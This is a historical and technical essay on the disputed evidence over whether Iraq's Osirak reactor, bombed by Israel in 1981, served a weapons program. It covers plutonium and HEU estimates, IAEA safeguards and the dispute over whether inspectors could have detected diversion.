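# Was Iraq's Osirak reactor part of a nuclear weapons program? The disputed evidence

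## The reactor, the raid and what is in dispute

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at the Tuwaitha nuclear center, about 25 kilometers from Baghdad. Israel said Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons and that the attack was self-defense. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, and France said the reactor's design and the precautions around it ruled out military use. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, set out these positions in a briefing that Shafaq News republished as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

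The argument has continued for decades after the raid, partly because governments keep using the raid as a precedent. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration believed that the raid had probably spared the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputed that in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), when American and Israeli officials were invoking the raid in debates about Iran. Fields (2025) returned to the case in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, after Israel had again bombed an adversary's nuclear facility.

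The name Osirak combines Osiris, the French class of reactor, with Iraq. Iraqis called the reactor Tammuz-1, after the month of the 1968 coup that brought the Ba'ath party to power, and its small companion reactor Tammuz-2.

### Two routes to a bomb

A fission bomb needs several kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. Two materials can be used, and Osirak was connected to both.

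One is uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and uranium with a high share is called highly enriched uranium, or HEU. Osirak's fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, so a government that took enough of it out of the fuel elements would have bomb material without further enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of HEU as its yardstick for one bomb. France had delivered about 12 kilograms. Gruemm, then the IAEA's deputy head in charge of inspections, concluded in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that Iraq could not have made a nuclear explosive from that first delivery even by taking all of it.

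The other material is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, which a reactor produces in large numbers. Osirak's fuel contained so little uranium-238 that it would have yielded little plutonium. Anyone who wanted plutonium in quantity would have had to put natural or depleted uranium in the core or in a layer around it, called a blanket, leave it there to absorb neutrons, then remove it and separate the plutonium chemically. Irradiated uranium is dangerously radioactive, so the separation requires a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians handle material by remote control. Iraq had stocks of natural and depleted uranium, and Italy had supplied hot cells. The IAEA's yardstick for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

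All of this equipment also has civilian uses. A research reactor generates no electricity. Scientists use its neutrons to make medical isotopes, study the structure of materials and test how metals and fuels withstand radiation. The UN General Assembly's *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (1983), a study by a group of experts for the UN secretary-general, describes the plans for Tuwaitha. Osirak was to have a hall for neutron-beam experiments and a loop for testing short sections of power-reactor fuel, since Iraq was considering buying a nuclear power plant. Tammuz-2 was a low-power replica of the larger core that let physicists take measurements cheaply.

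The experts and the IAEA both gave Osirak's power as 40 megawatts of heat. Many later accounts, including Reiter's, give 70 megawatts, the power of the original Osiris reactor in France. The difference matters because a more powerful reactor makes more plutonium, other things being equal.

### What the treaty asked of Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since the treaty came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Under these safeguards, inspectors visit nuclear sites to count and identify fuel, apply seals, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's declared accounts. They are looking for diversion, the secret removal of material from peaceful use.

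The treaty does not forbid members from owning a large research reactor, HEU fuel or hot cells, so Iraq could lawfully have everything the IAEA knew of at Tuwaitha, provided it declared its nuclear material and let inspectors in. Inspectors had been visiting since 1973. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that the last inspection before the raid, in January 1981, had found all the material in place.

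Such a clean record shows what Iraq had done with its material so far, but not what it would do once the reactor was running, and inspectors do not try to guess. Gruemm compared them to airport guards, who have to treat every passenger, however well dressed, as a possible carrier of weapons. He also quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who thought the safeguards were good as long as a country respected them, but pointed out that a country could repudiate them. The treaty lets a member leave at three months' notice. Israel had never joined the treaty, and kept its reactor at Dimona closed to the IAEA.

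### From the Soviet reactor to Resolution 487

Iraq's first reactor, a small Soviet one at Tuwaitha, started up in 1967 according to the IAEA and in 1968 according to Reiter. It ran at 2 megawatts and later at 5. Around the end of 1974, Iraq opened talks with France about a much bigger reactor. It first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, which by Reiter's account would have yielded enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and in 1975 offered the Osiris type instead, and the two governments completed the deal in 1976. Later in the decade, France tried to substitute Caramel, a new low-enriched fuel that is useless for a bomb. Iraq insisted on the highly enriched uranium (HEU) in the original agreement and got a first shipment of it.

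Construction began in 1979. In early April that year, saboteurs broke into a plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, and blew up reactor core components that were about to be shipped to Iraq. Time's *Attack* described the saboteurs as unidentified men and put the resulting delay at two years. Most later writers hold Israel responsible. In the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, counts the operation as a failure because the project continued. In 1980 an assassin killed a leading scientist on the Iraqi project. The National Security Archive attributes the killing to Israel, while Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible.

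The French fuel arrived in June 1980. In September Iraq went to war with Iran, and on the 30th Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha, causing slight damage. The CIA reported the strike the next day in its daily intelligence bulletin, a page of which appears in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says in *Osiraq / Tammuz I* that Israel's chief of army intelligence had urged the Iranians to attack the reactor.

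Israel's own attack came late on Sunday afternoon, 7 June 1981. Eight F-16s bombed the reactor in less than two minutes while F-15s flew cover. One bomb tore a hole in the containment building and another went in through it. Much of the structure fell into the reactor tank. Osirak held no fuel at the time, so the explosions released no dangerous radioactivity. The raid ended the possibility of making plutonium at Osirak, but Iraq's small stock of HEU was elsewhere in the complex and survived. In November inspectors counted all 39 French fuel assemblies, which contained about 12.5 kilograms of uranium.

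The number of dead is less certain than most accounts suggest. The usual figure, which the National Security Archive repeats, is ten Iraqi soldiers and one French engineer. But Iraqi officials told the UN experts that three people died, one of them a French technician. Two died in the attack and the third when a bomb exploded during the cleanup. Israel also put the toll at no more than three, according to Kroeger's UPI report from the same month, *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981). The lower figure may leave out soldiers at the anti-aircraft guns, but that is a guess.

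Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, won an election three weeks after the raid. His promise to stop any other enemy from acquiring nuclear weapons became known as the Begin Doctrine.

On 19 June the Security Council adopted its response, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*. In it the Council

- strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, and called on Israel not to repeat it;
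- described the attack as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system;
- recognized Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes;
- called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA; and
- held that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress".

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 487 by fifteen votes to none. The United States voted in favor, though its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had made clear that it would accept nothing "unfairly punitive", and the resolution contains no sanctions. The Council noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards had worked satisfactorily, but made no finding about what Iraq's leaders wanted. The resolution is therefore good evidence of how governments judged the use of force, but not of the reactor's purpose.

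### Capability, desire and program

Two days after the raid, the Israeli government explained it in a statement that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981). The government said that the reactor, "despite its camouflage, is designed to produce atomic bombs", that the target would be Israel, and that Iraq's ruler had said as much. It thus made claims about both the reactor's design and Iraq's intentions, and gave the impression that Iraq was already trying to build a bomb. These are separate claims, and much of the later dispute comes from treating proof of one as proof of another. Equally, a reactor badly suited to making bombs would not show that Iraq's intentions were innocent.

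The claim about capability is that Osirak, with the fuel and laboratories Iraq had or could get, could supply enough material for a weapon. This depends on how much plutonium the core could make and whether Iraq could have made it while inspectors and French technicians were watching. The claim about desire is that Saddam Hussein and the men around him wanted a bomb. Saddam became president in 1979 but had held much of the power for years before that. The claim about a program is that by June 1981 Iraq had an organized effort to build a bomb, with a mandate, staff and a budget.

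A reactor can be capable of supplying material for a bomb even if nobody in charge of it wants one. The IAEA plans for diversion at every large research reactor, though most owners have never attempted it. A leader can also want a bomb but lack the material and organization to build one. Ramberg's article for the Arms Control Association describes Saddam in roughly this position. From 1978 onward, Saddam told aides in private that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, but in Ramberg's view the reactor was unlikely to provide the material and the nuclear effort as a whole was drifting. Iraq also didn't need Osirak to have a weapons program. By the late 1980s, with the reactor in ruins, it had one based on enriching uranium. A program that no leader wants would be the most unusual case, because mandates and budgets come from the top, though a program may continue for a while after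 its patron loses interest.

Hedging falls between wanting a nuclear weapon and having a program to build one. A government that hedges acquires a reactor and trains physicists but puts off deciding whether to build a weapon, perhaps forever. Because nuclear technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes, a hedging government looks from outside much like one that has decided to build a weapon. Iraq's request for a gas-graphite reactor, for example, is hard to explain by scientific interest alone, but it is about equally consistent with a plan to build a bomb and a wish to keep that option open.

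Two scholars who both doubt that the raid was a success disagree about whether Iraq already had a nuclear weapons program. Reiter writes that an Iraqi program predated the attack and was to use plutonium from Osirak, and he reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the NPT. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". They largely agree about the reactor itself. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Braut-Hegghammer, like Reiter, found Osirak badly designed for supporting a weapons program. They may disagree partly because they define "program" differently. An order from Saddam, with no dedicated staff or money behind it, could count as a program under a loose definition but not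 under the stricter one used here.

Whether the raid delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb is also disputed, and answers to the first three questions do not settle it. Israel's attack was a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, so its worth depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. If Osirak could never have supplied plutonium for a bomb, destroying it cannot have delayed a plutonium weapon by much, but the attack may still have changed what Saddam did next.

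Each question calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Where that evidence runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could Osirak supply bomb material? | The reactor's power and core layout, fuel deliveries, inspection plans, the presence of French staff | Physics sets an upper limit on output; whether anyone would have noticed is a judgment about people |
| Did Iraq's leaders want a bomb? | Saddam's speeches and recorded meetings, the equipment Iraq tried to buy | Boasts and purchases also fit hedging |
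| Did a weapons program exist in 1981? | Orders, budgets and staffing; memoirs of and interviews with Iraqi scientists | Participants had reasons to inflate their past work or to play it down |
| What did the raid cause? | The size and direction of Iraq's effort before and after June 1981 | Nobody can observe the Iraq that kept its reactor |

Israeli and American intelligence reports are indirect evidence on all four questions, because they record what officials believed. They are most useful for judging whether the decision to attack was reasonable when Begin's government made it. The government could study the reactor's design, the inspection results, Iraq's purchases and Saddam's public threats, but it did not have the recordings of Saddam's meetings or the scientists' later testimony, much of which became available only after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

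## How much bomb material the reactor could have made

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year range from about a quarter of a kilogram to 25 kilograms. By the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, Iraq would have needed about thirty years to make enough for its first weapon at the low end, and could have made enough for three weapons a year at the high end. The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how much uranium would be added to the reactor and where, not because of disagreements about physics. Some may also be based on the wrong figure for the reactor's power.

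### Why the reactor made little plutonium by itself

A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons on average when it splits. One of these has to split another nucleus, or the chain reaction dies out. Uranium-235 nuclei absorb another 0.2 or so without splitting. That leaves roughly 1.2 neutrons per fission. Some escape, and the water, the metal structure and the control rods absorb others. Plutonium forms only when uranium-238 captures one of the remaining neutrons.

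Osirak was a light-water reactor, in which ordinary water cooled the core and slowed the neutrons to speeds at which they split uranium-235 most readily. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons than graphite or heavy water does, leaving fewer to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, so a full load of about 12 kilograms held less than a kilogram of uranium-238. The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979), a memorandum by several American intelligence agencies, predicted that no more than a few grams of plutonium would build up in the fuel. Gruemm called the amount negligible.

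Iraq first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that can sustain a chain reaction in a fuel as dilute as natural uranium because graphite absorbs so few neutrons. Plutonium builds up throughout the fuel as the reactor runs. The reactor would have yielded enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, partly because of this design, but to make that much it would also have had to be much more powerful than Osirak.

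A fairer comparison holds the power constant. David Albright, a physicist who took part in the inspections of Iraq in the 1990s, writes in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that a 40-megawatt reactor using natural uranium and heavy water can make about 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Osirak could have approached that figure at the same power only with a great deal of extra uranium in and around its core. The gap in maximum output is therefore smaller than the usual contrast between the two types suggests. The bigger difference is that a natural-uranium reactor makes plutonium in the fuel it needs anyway, whereas Osirak's operators would have had to bring in uranium that the reactor did not need in order to run. A few uranium samples in the core would have been unremarkable, since a materials-testing reactor exists to irradiate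 things, but making kilograms of plutonium takes far more uranium than that.

### Forty megawatts, and which Tammuz

Reiter uses 70 megawatts in his main text but explains in a note that Osirak could have run at only 40, because the version in Iraq had a heavy-water moderator attached. Albright and FAS both give 40. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), written two years after the raid, gives a range of 40 to 70. Forty is the better number for estimating how much bomb material Iraq could have made with the reactor as France built it. Using 70 instead raises the estimate by three-quarters if the other assumptions stay the same.

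The reactors' names also cause confusion. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins, called Osirak Tammuz-2 instead of Tammuz-1, and newspapers followed him. A reader who reads that "Tammuz 2" could not have made enough plutonium for weapons may think this refers to the actual Tammuz-2, a small reactor for which nobody would dispute the claim. The small reactor had a power of 800 kilowatts, one-fiftieth of Osirak's. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later left the country, called it almost useless for making plutonium.

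### A rough calculation

The physics gives a simple way to compare the estimates. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A megawatt-day, the energy from one megawatt sustained for a day, is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, so it takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions. If uranium-238 captured exactly one neutron for each of those fissions, the result would be the same number of plutonium atoms, and they would weigh 1.07 grams. Hence:

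plutonium per year (grams) ≈ megawatts × days at full power × 1.07 × *C*

Here *C* is the number of neutrons that uranium-238 captures per fission. If Osirak ran at 40 megawatts for 70 percent of the year, which would be good for a research reactor, it would generate about 10,200 megawatt-days a year. It would then make about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium a year if *C* is 0.1, or about 8.7 kilograms if *C* is 0.8.

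*C* is low if natural uranium fills only some spare positions in the core, and high if there is uranium both in the core and in an extensive blanket around it. It cannot exceed about 1.2, because there are no more neutrons to capture, and it would be well below that in a pool of ordinary water. The formula's results are slightly too high because it does not subtract the plutonium that the reactor destroys before anyone removes it. Calculating *C* for a particular arrangement in Osirak takes a detailed model of the core, but the formula shows which estimates are plausible and which assumptions each depends on.

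Making plutonium would also have required a lot of fuel. In the same 10,200 megawatt-days, Osirak would have used up about 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the first French delivery contained. Since a reactor stops working long before it has consumed all the uranium-235 in its core, Osirak would have needed several fresh loads a year, all of which had to come from France. The CIA analysts of 1983 thought that three or four loads would keep the reactor running steadily at full power in normal use, apparently for a year, and that adding a blanket would raise this to about six.

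### The published estimates

In the second half of 1979, Iraqi scientists estimated that the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Iraq's declarations to inspectors in the 1990s. Iraq continued to deny that it meant to make any plutonium outside safeguards. Albright, who reports this, adds that unofficial French estimates were about twice as high as Iraq's and Israeli estimates about four times as high. The figures of 4 and 8 kilograms in later accounts come from multiplying the Iraqi estimate by two and four.

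Reiter collected several other estimates. Christopher Herzig, an IAEA official, thought Osirak might produce enough material for a bomb every four years. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares studies for the US Congress, estimated that producing that much would take ten to thirty years under the most likely circumstances. Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid as a success in a 2004 article, used a figure of 25 kilograms a year.

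In the table, estimates originally given in bombs are converted at 8 kilograms per bomb. The last column shows the value of *C* that each estimate would require if Osirak ran at 40 megawatts for 70 percent of the year.

| Estimate | Date | Plutonium per year | Assumptions | Required *C* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraqi scientists, from Albright | Late 1979 | 2 kg | A maximum; arrangement unknown | 0.18 |
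| US agencies, from the CIA memorandum | October 1979 | 4 kg at most (two or more years per bomb) | Natural uranium in core positions; reactor running around the clock | 0.37 at most |
| French, unofficial, from Albright | Unknown | About 4 kg | Unknown | 0.37 |
| Israeli, from Albright | Unknown | About 8 kg | Unknown | 0.73 |
| CRS, from Reiter | June 1981 | 0.3 to 0.8 kg (10 to 30 years per bomb) | "Most likely" circumstances; inspectors evaded | 0.02 to 0.07 |
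| Gruemm, IAEA | December 1981 | 8 to 16 kg (one or two bombs) | Uranium in the core and in a blanket; several fuel loads a year | 0.73 to 1.5 |
| Herzig, IAEA, from Reiter | 1983 | About 2 kg (four years per bomb) | Inspectors evaded | 0.18 |
| CIA, from *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* | June 1983 | About 1 kg | Natural uranium in vacant core positions; constant full power | 0.09 |
| CIA, same assessment | June 1983 | Up to 10 kg | A blanket around the core | 0.92 |
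| Tamsett, from Reiter | 2004 | 25 kg | Unknown | 2.3 |

The two CIA figures from 1983 are the most useful in the table because the same analysts considered the same reactor and changed only where the uranium was placed, which made a tenfold difference. They were writing about Osirak as France might rebuild it, probably with less enriched fuel, although Reiter quotes their figures as if they applied to the original reactor. The differences between the two versions should not change the order of magnitude.

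The two IAEA officials probably disagreed less than it appears. Gruemm was describing the optimum configuration, the worst case that inspectors have to plan for. He mentioned it to argue that nobody could hide it, since the operators would have had to alter the reactor visibly and use several cores' worth of fuel a year. People who quoted his figure of one or two bombs a year without those conditions presented a maximum as a forecast. According to Reiter, the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon did this in his book on the raid. The top of Gruemm's range is high even for a maximum. Making 16 kilograms of plutonium a year at 40 megawatts would take about one neutron capture per fission, with the reactor at full power every day.

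Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms is too high for the reactor that France built. Even if Osirak had run continuously at 40 megawatts, producing that much would have required about 1.6 captures per fission, more than the spare neutrons available. At 70 megawatts it would have been theoretically possible, but only with 0.9 captures per fission and no downtime. Reiter rejected the figure because it was far above all the others, but these calculations are a better reason to reject it.

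The French and Israeli estimates are harder to judge because nobody has published who made them, when, or for what arrangement. But making 8 kilograms a year requires a *C* of about 0.7, which means putting a large amount of uranium around the core. The Israeli figure may well have been right for the reactor's maximum plutonium output. To use it as a prediction, Israel also had to assume that Iraq would install a uranium blanket, keep it there, and have enough French fuel to run the reactor.

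Some critics of the IAEA claimed that Iraq could have made plutonium secretly, without altering the core, in a hidden laboratory 40 meters under the reactor, a depth they later corrected to 4 meters. Gruemm answered that this was the vault for the control-rod machinery, and that a thick concrete slab and a heavy steel plate shielded it from the neutrons needed to make plutonium. A separate underground room did receive a beam of neutrons for experiments. Uranium placed there would have made some plutonium, but Gruemm judged the possible rate to be far below that of a loaded core and blanket.

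Leaving aside the extremes, the estimates fall into two groups. With natural uranium only in the core, Osirak could have made perhaps 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, so one bomb's worth would have taken four to eight years. With a uranium blanket around the core as well, it could have made about 8 to 10 kilograms a year, or roughly a bomb's worth. The American memorandum of 1979 does not quite fit either group, since its analysts said that core positions alone might yield a bomb's worth in two years. They may have assumed that a bomb needed less than 8 kilograms, or that there would be more natural uranium in the core.

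All of these figures assume that the reactor worked properly, but Osirak had not yet started up. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge program, reported in 2004 that the aluminum pipes leading to the reactor had flaws that would eventually have cost about $25 million to repair. He doubted that Osirak could produce bomb material quickly. Iraq would also have had to separate the plutonium from the irradiated uranium and build a weapon, and no production estimate includes the time for that.

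### The fuel as bomb material

Iraq could have built a bomb sooner by taking the HEU out of Osirak's fuel. American analysts in 1979 worried about this more than about plutonium. They thought Iraq could succeed before the mid-to-late 1980s only by this route or by buying bomb material abroad. They estimated that if France supplied a first load of fuel for each of the two reactors, Iraq might turn it into one weapon as early as 1981, though more likely in 1983 or 1984. They added that Iraq would have to end safeguards or violate them conspicuously to do this.

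Figures for the first French delivery of HEU to Iraq range from 11.5 to 12.5 kilograms. Albright's inventory, based on Iraqi declarations, lists about 12.3 kilograms of uranium. At 93 percent enrichment, that contains 11.4 kilograms of uranium-235, so some of the variation may come from counting all the uranium in some cases and only the uranium-235 in others. Albright lists this fuel under Tammuz-2, the smaller reactor, and all but one of the fuel elements had been slightly irradiated. Iraq had apparently used its only French load there and was still waiting for a load for Osirak.

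France had reportedly agreed to sell 72 kilograms in six deliveries and to allow no more than two loads, about 24 kilograms, in Iraq at any time. In 1979, the American analysts expected at least 23 kilograms for the two initial loads and thought that generous spares might bring the total to 80, enough for several weapons.

The cap of 24 kilograms was just below the IAEA's threshold of 25, but that threshold is for planning inspections and is not the physical minimum for a bomb. Albright allowed 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium per bomb in projecting what Iraq might have built by the late 1990s, and the American analysts treated 23 kilograms as sufficient. The single load that Iraq received falls short by any of these measures. A second load would have put Iraq at or above the amount needed for a bomb, and Gruemm's inspectors planned to visit every two weeks once the HEU on the site exceeded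 the IAEA's threshold.

The danger was smaller than the full 72 kilograms suggests, because France would have delivered the fuel in stages while the reactor used up earlier loads, and because irradiation makes fuel harder to handle. The American analysts knew that France was considering irradiating the fuel before delivery as a precaution. They noted that this would complicate making a bomb but would not reduce the number of bombs the material could yield, and they doubted that France would insist on it if Iraq objected strongly.

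Iraq could not have used the same fuel for both routes, because removing the HEU would have shut down Osirak and ended any plutonium production. CIA analysts thought the reactor would need about six loads of 12 kilograms, the whole amount on order, to run steadily with a blanket, apparently for a single year. A government that wanted plutonium quickly would therefore have used up its entire contract almost at once and had to ask France for more. Taking the HEU instead would have given Iraq one weapon, or a few at most, and left it without a working reactor. Iraq did eventually choose to take the HEU, in the crisis after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. By then it also held about 27 kilograms of Soviet uranium enriched to 80 percent, more than half of its total of 39.5 kilograms of HEU.

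### What Caramel fuel would have changed

The uranium in Caramel, the fuel France had tried to substitute for HEU, was only about 7 percent uranium-235. Iraq would have had to enrich it much further to use it in a bomb, and it had no plant to do so.

Iraq's refusal of Caramel may be evidence of its intentions, but that is a separate question from what the fuel could do. France seems to have offered Iraq something in exchange for accepting Caramel. Iraq told inspectors that in 1980 France had invited it to help develop a chemical method of enriching uranium, and Hamza told Albright that the invitation depended on Iraq's accepting Caramel. His account is uncertain because former colleagues and inspectors have accused him of exaggeration. If he was right, France was willing to share knowledge of enrichment to keep enriched uranium out of Iraq. France then kept to the original contract, which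 Reiter attributes largely to the fact that Caramel was not yet commercially available.

In 1979, American analysts thought that France might be technically able to switch fuels if construction slipped past 1981, though they expected it to send HEU for at least the first loads. Construction did slip. In January 1982, seven months after the raid, the French foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, told parliament that a rebuilt reactor would get only fuel unsuitable for weapons, according to JTA's *France Places Conditions on Reconstructing Iraq's Nuke Reactor* (1982). An undamaged Osirak might therefore have run on Caramel for most of the 1980s. But France made this promise under a new president, about a reactor it had not yet rebuilt, and it might not have imposed the same terms on an existing one.

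Caramel would have closed off the HEU route, but its effect on plutonium production is less clear. Reiter writes that the fuel was less suited to making plutonium. The CIA analysts expected a rebuilt Osirak to run on less enriched fuel, but still estimated that it could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, or up to 10 with a blanket. The physics supports the CIA analysts on this point, because fuel that is 93 percent uranium-238 makes more plutonium than HEU does, although most of it stays inside French fuel that inspectors count. Iraq could also still have put natural uranium beside the Caramel fuel to make plutonium.

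### Richard Wilson's visit

Wilson visited Tuwaitha in December 1982, eighteen months after the bombing, and described what he found in *Nature* in March 1983. The CIA reported that many components below ground had suffered little or no damage, so a physicist who knew reactors could still work out how this one had fitted together.

Much of what later writers know about Osirak's layout comes from Wilson's article. Reiter cites it, along with Gruemm, for the heavy-water moderator that limited the reactor to 40 megawatts, and also for the point that a uranium blanket would have been easy to see. Meney reported Wilson's overall conclusion in a short Christian Science Monitor item, *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely*. Wilson wrote that the reactor was not suitable for making enough plutonium for nuclear weapons, and that Iraq would need another nine years if it wanted a weapon.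 That would fit a production rate of about 1 kilogram a year, the same as the CIA's estimate without a blanket.

By 2003 Wilson was speaking of decades instead of years, and he later said that a French engineer, Yves Girard, had deliberately designed Osirak to be unsuitable for making bombs. His inspection supports the more modest claim that Osirak was a poor choice for anyone who wanted plutonium and could get something better. The core was compact, sat in ordinary water and used a fuel that makes almost no plutonium. But Gruemm, who defended the safeguards at Osirak as firmly as anyone, still calculated that the reactor could make at least one bomb's worth a year if its operators rebuilt the surroundings of the core and had enough fuel.

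The Monitor also reported that Wilson had found no indication that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, but this is much weaker evidence than his account of the hardware. Osirak had never operated, so it could not contain irradiated uranium or any other trace of misuse, and any blanket would have been installed later. The wreckage would therefore have looked the same whether Iraq wanted the reactor only for research or planned to misuse it once it was running. Any orders from Saddam would have been in Baghdad offices, and Wilson saw the site as a guest of the government whose intentions were in question.

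Wilson later said that Saddam would clearly have liked a nuclear bomb, but that the issue was whether the procedures around the reactor were enough to stop him, and he thought they were. He said this in a statement circulated during the debate about bombing Iran by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that puts experts in touch with journalists. He also called Iraq's nuclear program before 1981 peaceful. He may have been right, but inspecting the reactor's ruins could not have shown him whether the program was peaceful.

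## Whether inspectors and French technicians would have caught a diversion

To make plutonium secretly at Osirak, Iraq would have had to get past IAEA inspectors, cameras and seals, a resident French staff, and France's control of the fuel. In June 1981 some of this oversight was planned but not yet in place, because the reactor had not started up. So much of the dispute is about what the IAEA and France would have done later.

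### The layers of oversight

IAEA inspectors were present when the first French fuel arrived in June 1980, and the agency then planned two or three visits a year. Gruemm thought this was enough while Iraq held less than a bomb's worth of HEU. He planned fortnightly visits for a larger stock, but these might have become less frequent once the reactor had run for a while, because Iraq would have needed longer to extract HEU from highly radioactive fuel. At each visit inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements and measured the enrichment of fresh ones. In a running reactor they would also have looked for the blue glow that real fuel, unlike dummies, gives off under water. Iraq could hardly have taken enough HEU for a bomb without their noticing, because the reactor could not have run without that fuel. But inspectors who count declared fuel can miss natural uranium that the operators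 put in after one visit and take out before the next.

Gruemm planned to cover that gap with tamper-proof pairs of cameras, and according to the Arms Control Association article, the agreed safeguards also included lead seals on the fuel rods. The seals would have revealed tampering with the French fuel but not the presence of other uranium. The cameras would have recorded everything entering or leaving the reactor pool without identifying it. A few extra samples might have passed as experiments, but hundreds would have been hard to explain in a country that did little materials research.

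The French staff would have been harder to fool. They were to manage the reactor through 1989, and according to Reiter they filed daily reports. Herbert Kouts, who ran the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, testified that even if Iraq kept them out of other buildings, they could have watched for the heavy shielded casks that carry irradiated uranium and for odd patterns on the control room's chart recorders (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). He said uranium around the core might also have given off up to a tenth as much heat as the core, so it would have needed a cooling system that was difficult to hide. The French could not have seen what went on in laboratories closed to them, or anything that happened after they left.

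France also controlled the fuel. Kouts estimated that producing plutonium at the maximum rate would take 100 to 200 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. By either that estimate or the CIA's lower one, Iraq would have used all the fuel in its French contract within a year. France had to tell the IAEA about deliveries in advance and had pledged to withhold fuel if Iraq misused the reactor. These controls strongly limited fast production but did little to prevent slow production, because irradiating a little natural uranium in spare core positions would have used hardly any extra fuel. That method would have produced only about a kilogram of plutonium a year, however, so Iraq would have had to hide the work for eight years to get enough for one bomb.

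### Roger Richter's testimony

The best-known case against the safeguards came from Roger Richter, an American inspector in the IAEA section that covered Iraq. He resigned on 16 June 1981 and testified to the Senate committee three days later, describing how Iraq could make plutonium without creating a discrepancy in its declared accounts.

1. Iraq would start with its roughly 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. Portugal had reported the shipment to the IAEA, but inspectors do not check yellowcake until someone purifies it.
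2. Using equipment from Italy, Iraq would turn the yellowcake into uranium metal or oxide without declaring it.
3. It would irradiate this uranium in Osirak between inspections, which came about four months apart.
4. Inspectors needed visas and gave weeks of notice, so the operators could empty the reactor before they arrived.
5. Iraq would then separate the plutonium in the Italian hot cells, which inspectors could not enter unless Iraq declared nuclear material there.

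Richter thought the IAEA could track the HEU very well. A year earlier, he had warned the US mission to the IAEA that Iraq had an "aggressive, coordinated program" to develop a weapons capability within five years. His evidence was mainly the equipment and the yellowcake, which are better evidence of capability than of a weapons program. The yellowcake is still a problem for Iraq's defenders. When the committee's chairman asked why Iraq might want so much of it, Kouts could not think of a reason.

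Senator Alan Cranston, who had brought Richter to the committee, also produced two internal IAEA memos. One, sent to Gruemm in March 1981, discussed technically feasible ways to divert plutonium. It warned that searching for undeclared material fell outside the standard safeguards agreement, and that some countries were very unlikely to accept the inspections required. The other, dated four days before the raid, predicted that governments would "laugh their heads off" at a proposal to look for hidden plutonium production.

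The State Department replied that the memos showed the IAEA working on the problem, which is fair. But the memos also show that IAEA staff expected resistance, and Gruemm's December 1981 article gives little hint of this. He wrote that Iraq had indicated it would accept any approach that did not single out Osirak, and that other countries already accepted similar measures. But Iraq had not yet signed the detailed arrangements. John Boright, a State Department official, told the senators that these were still under discussion when Israel attacked.

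### How the IAEA and others answered him

A rebuttal in the committee's record carries the IAEA's name, but American officials evidently wrote it, and the IAEA then confirmed its description of the agency's plans. The rebuttal disputed Richter's claim that Iraq's agreement limited the IAEA to three inspections a year. The agreement allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at each French reactor, some of them unannounced, plus extra visits when fuel arrived. According to Reiter, Christopher Herzig of the IAEA expected inspectors to visit every two to four weeks once Osirak was running, with cameras monitoring it between visits.

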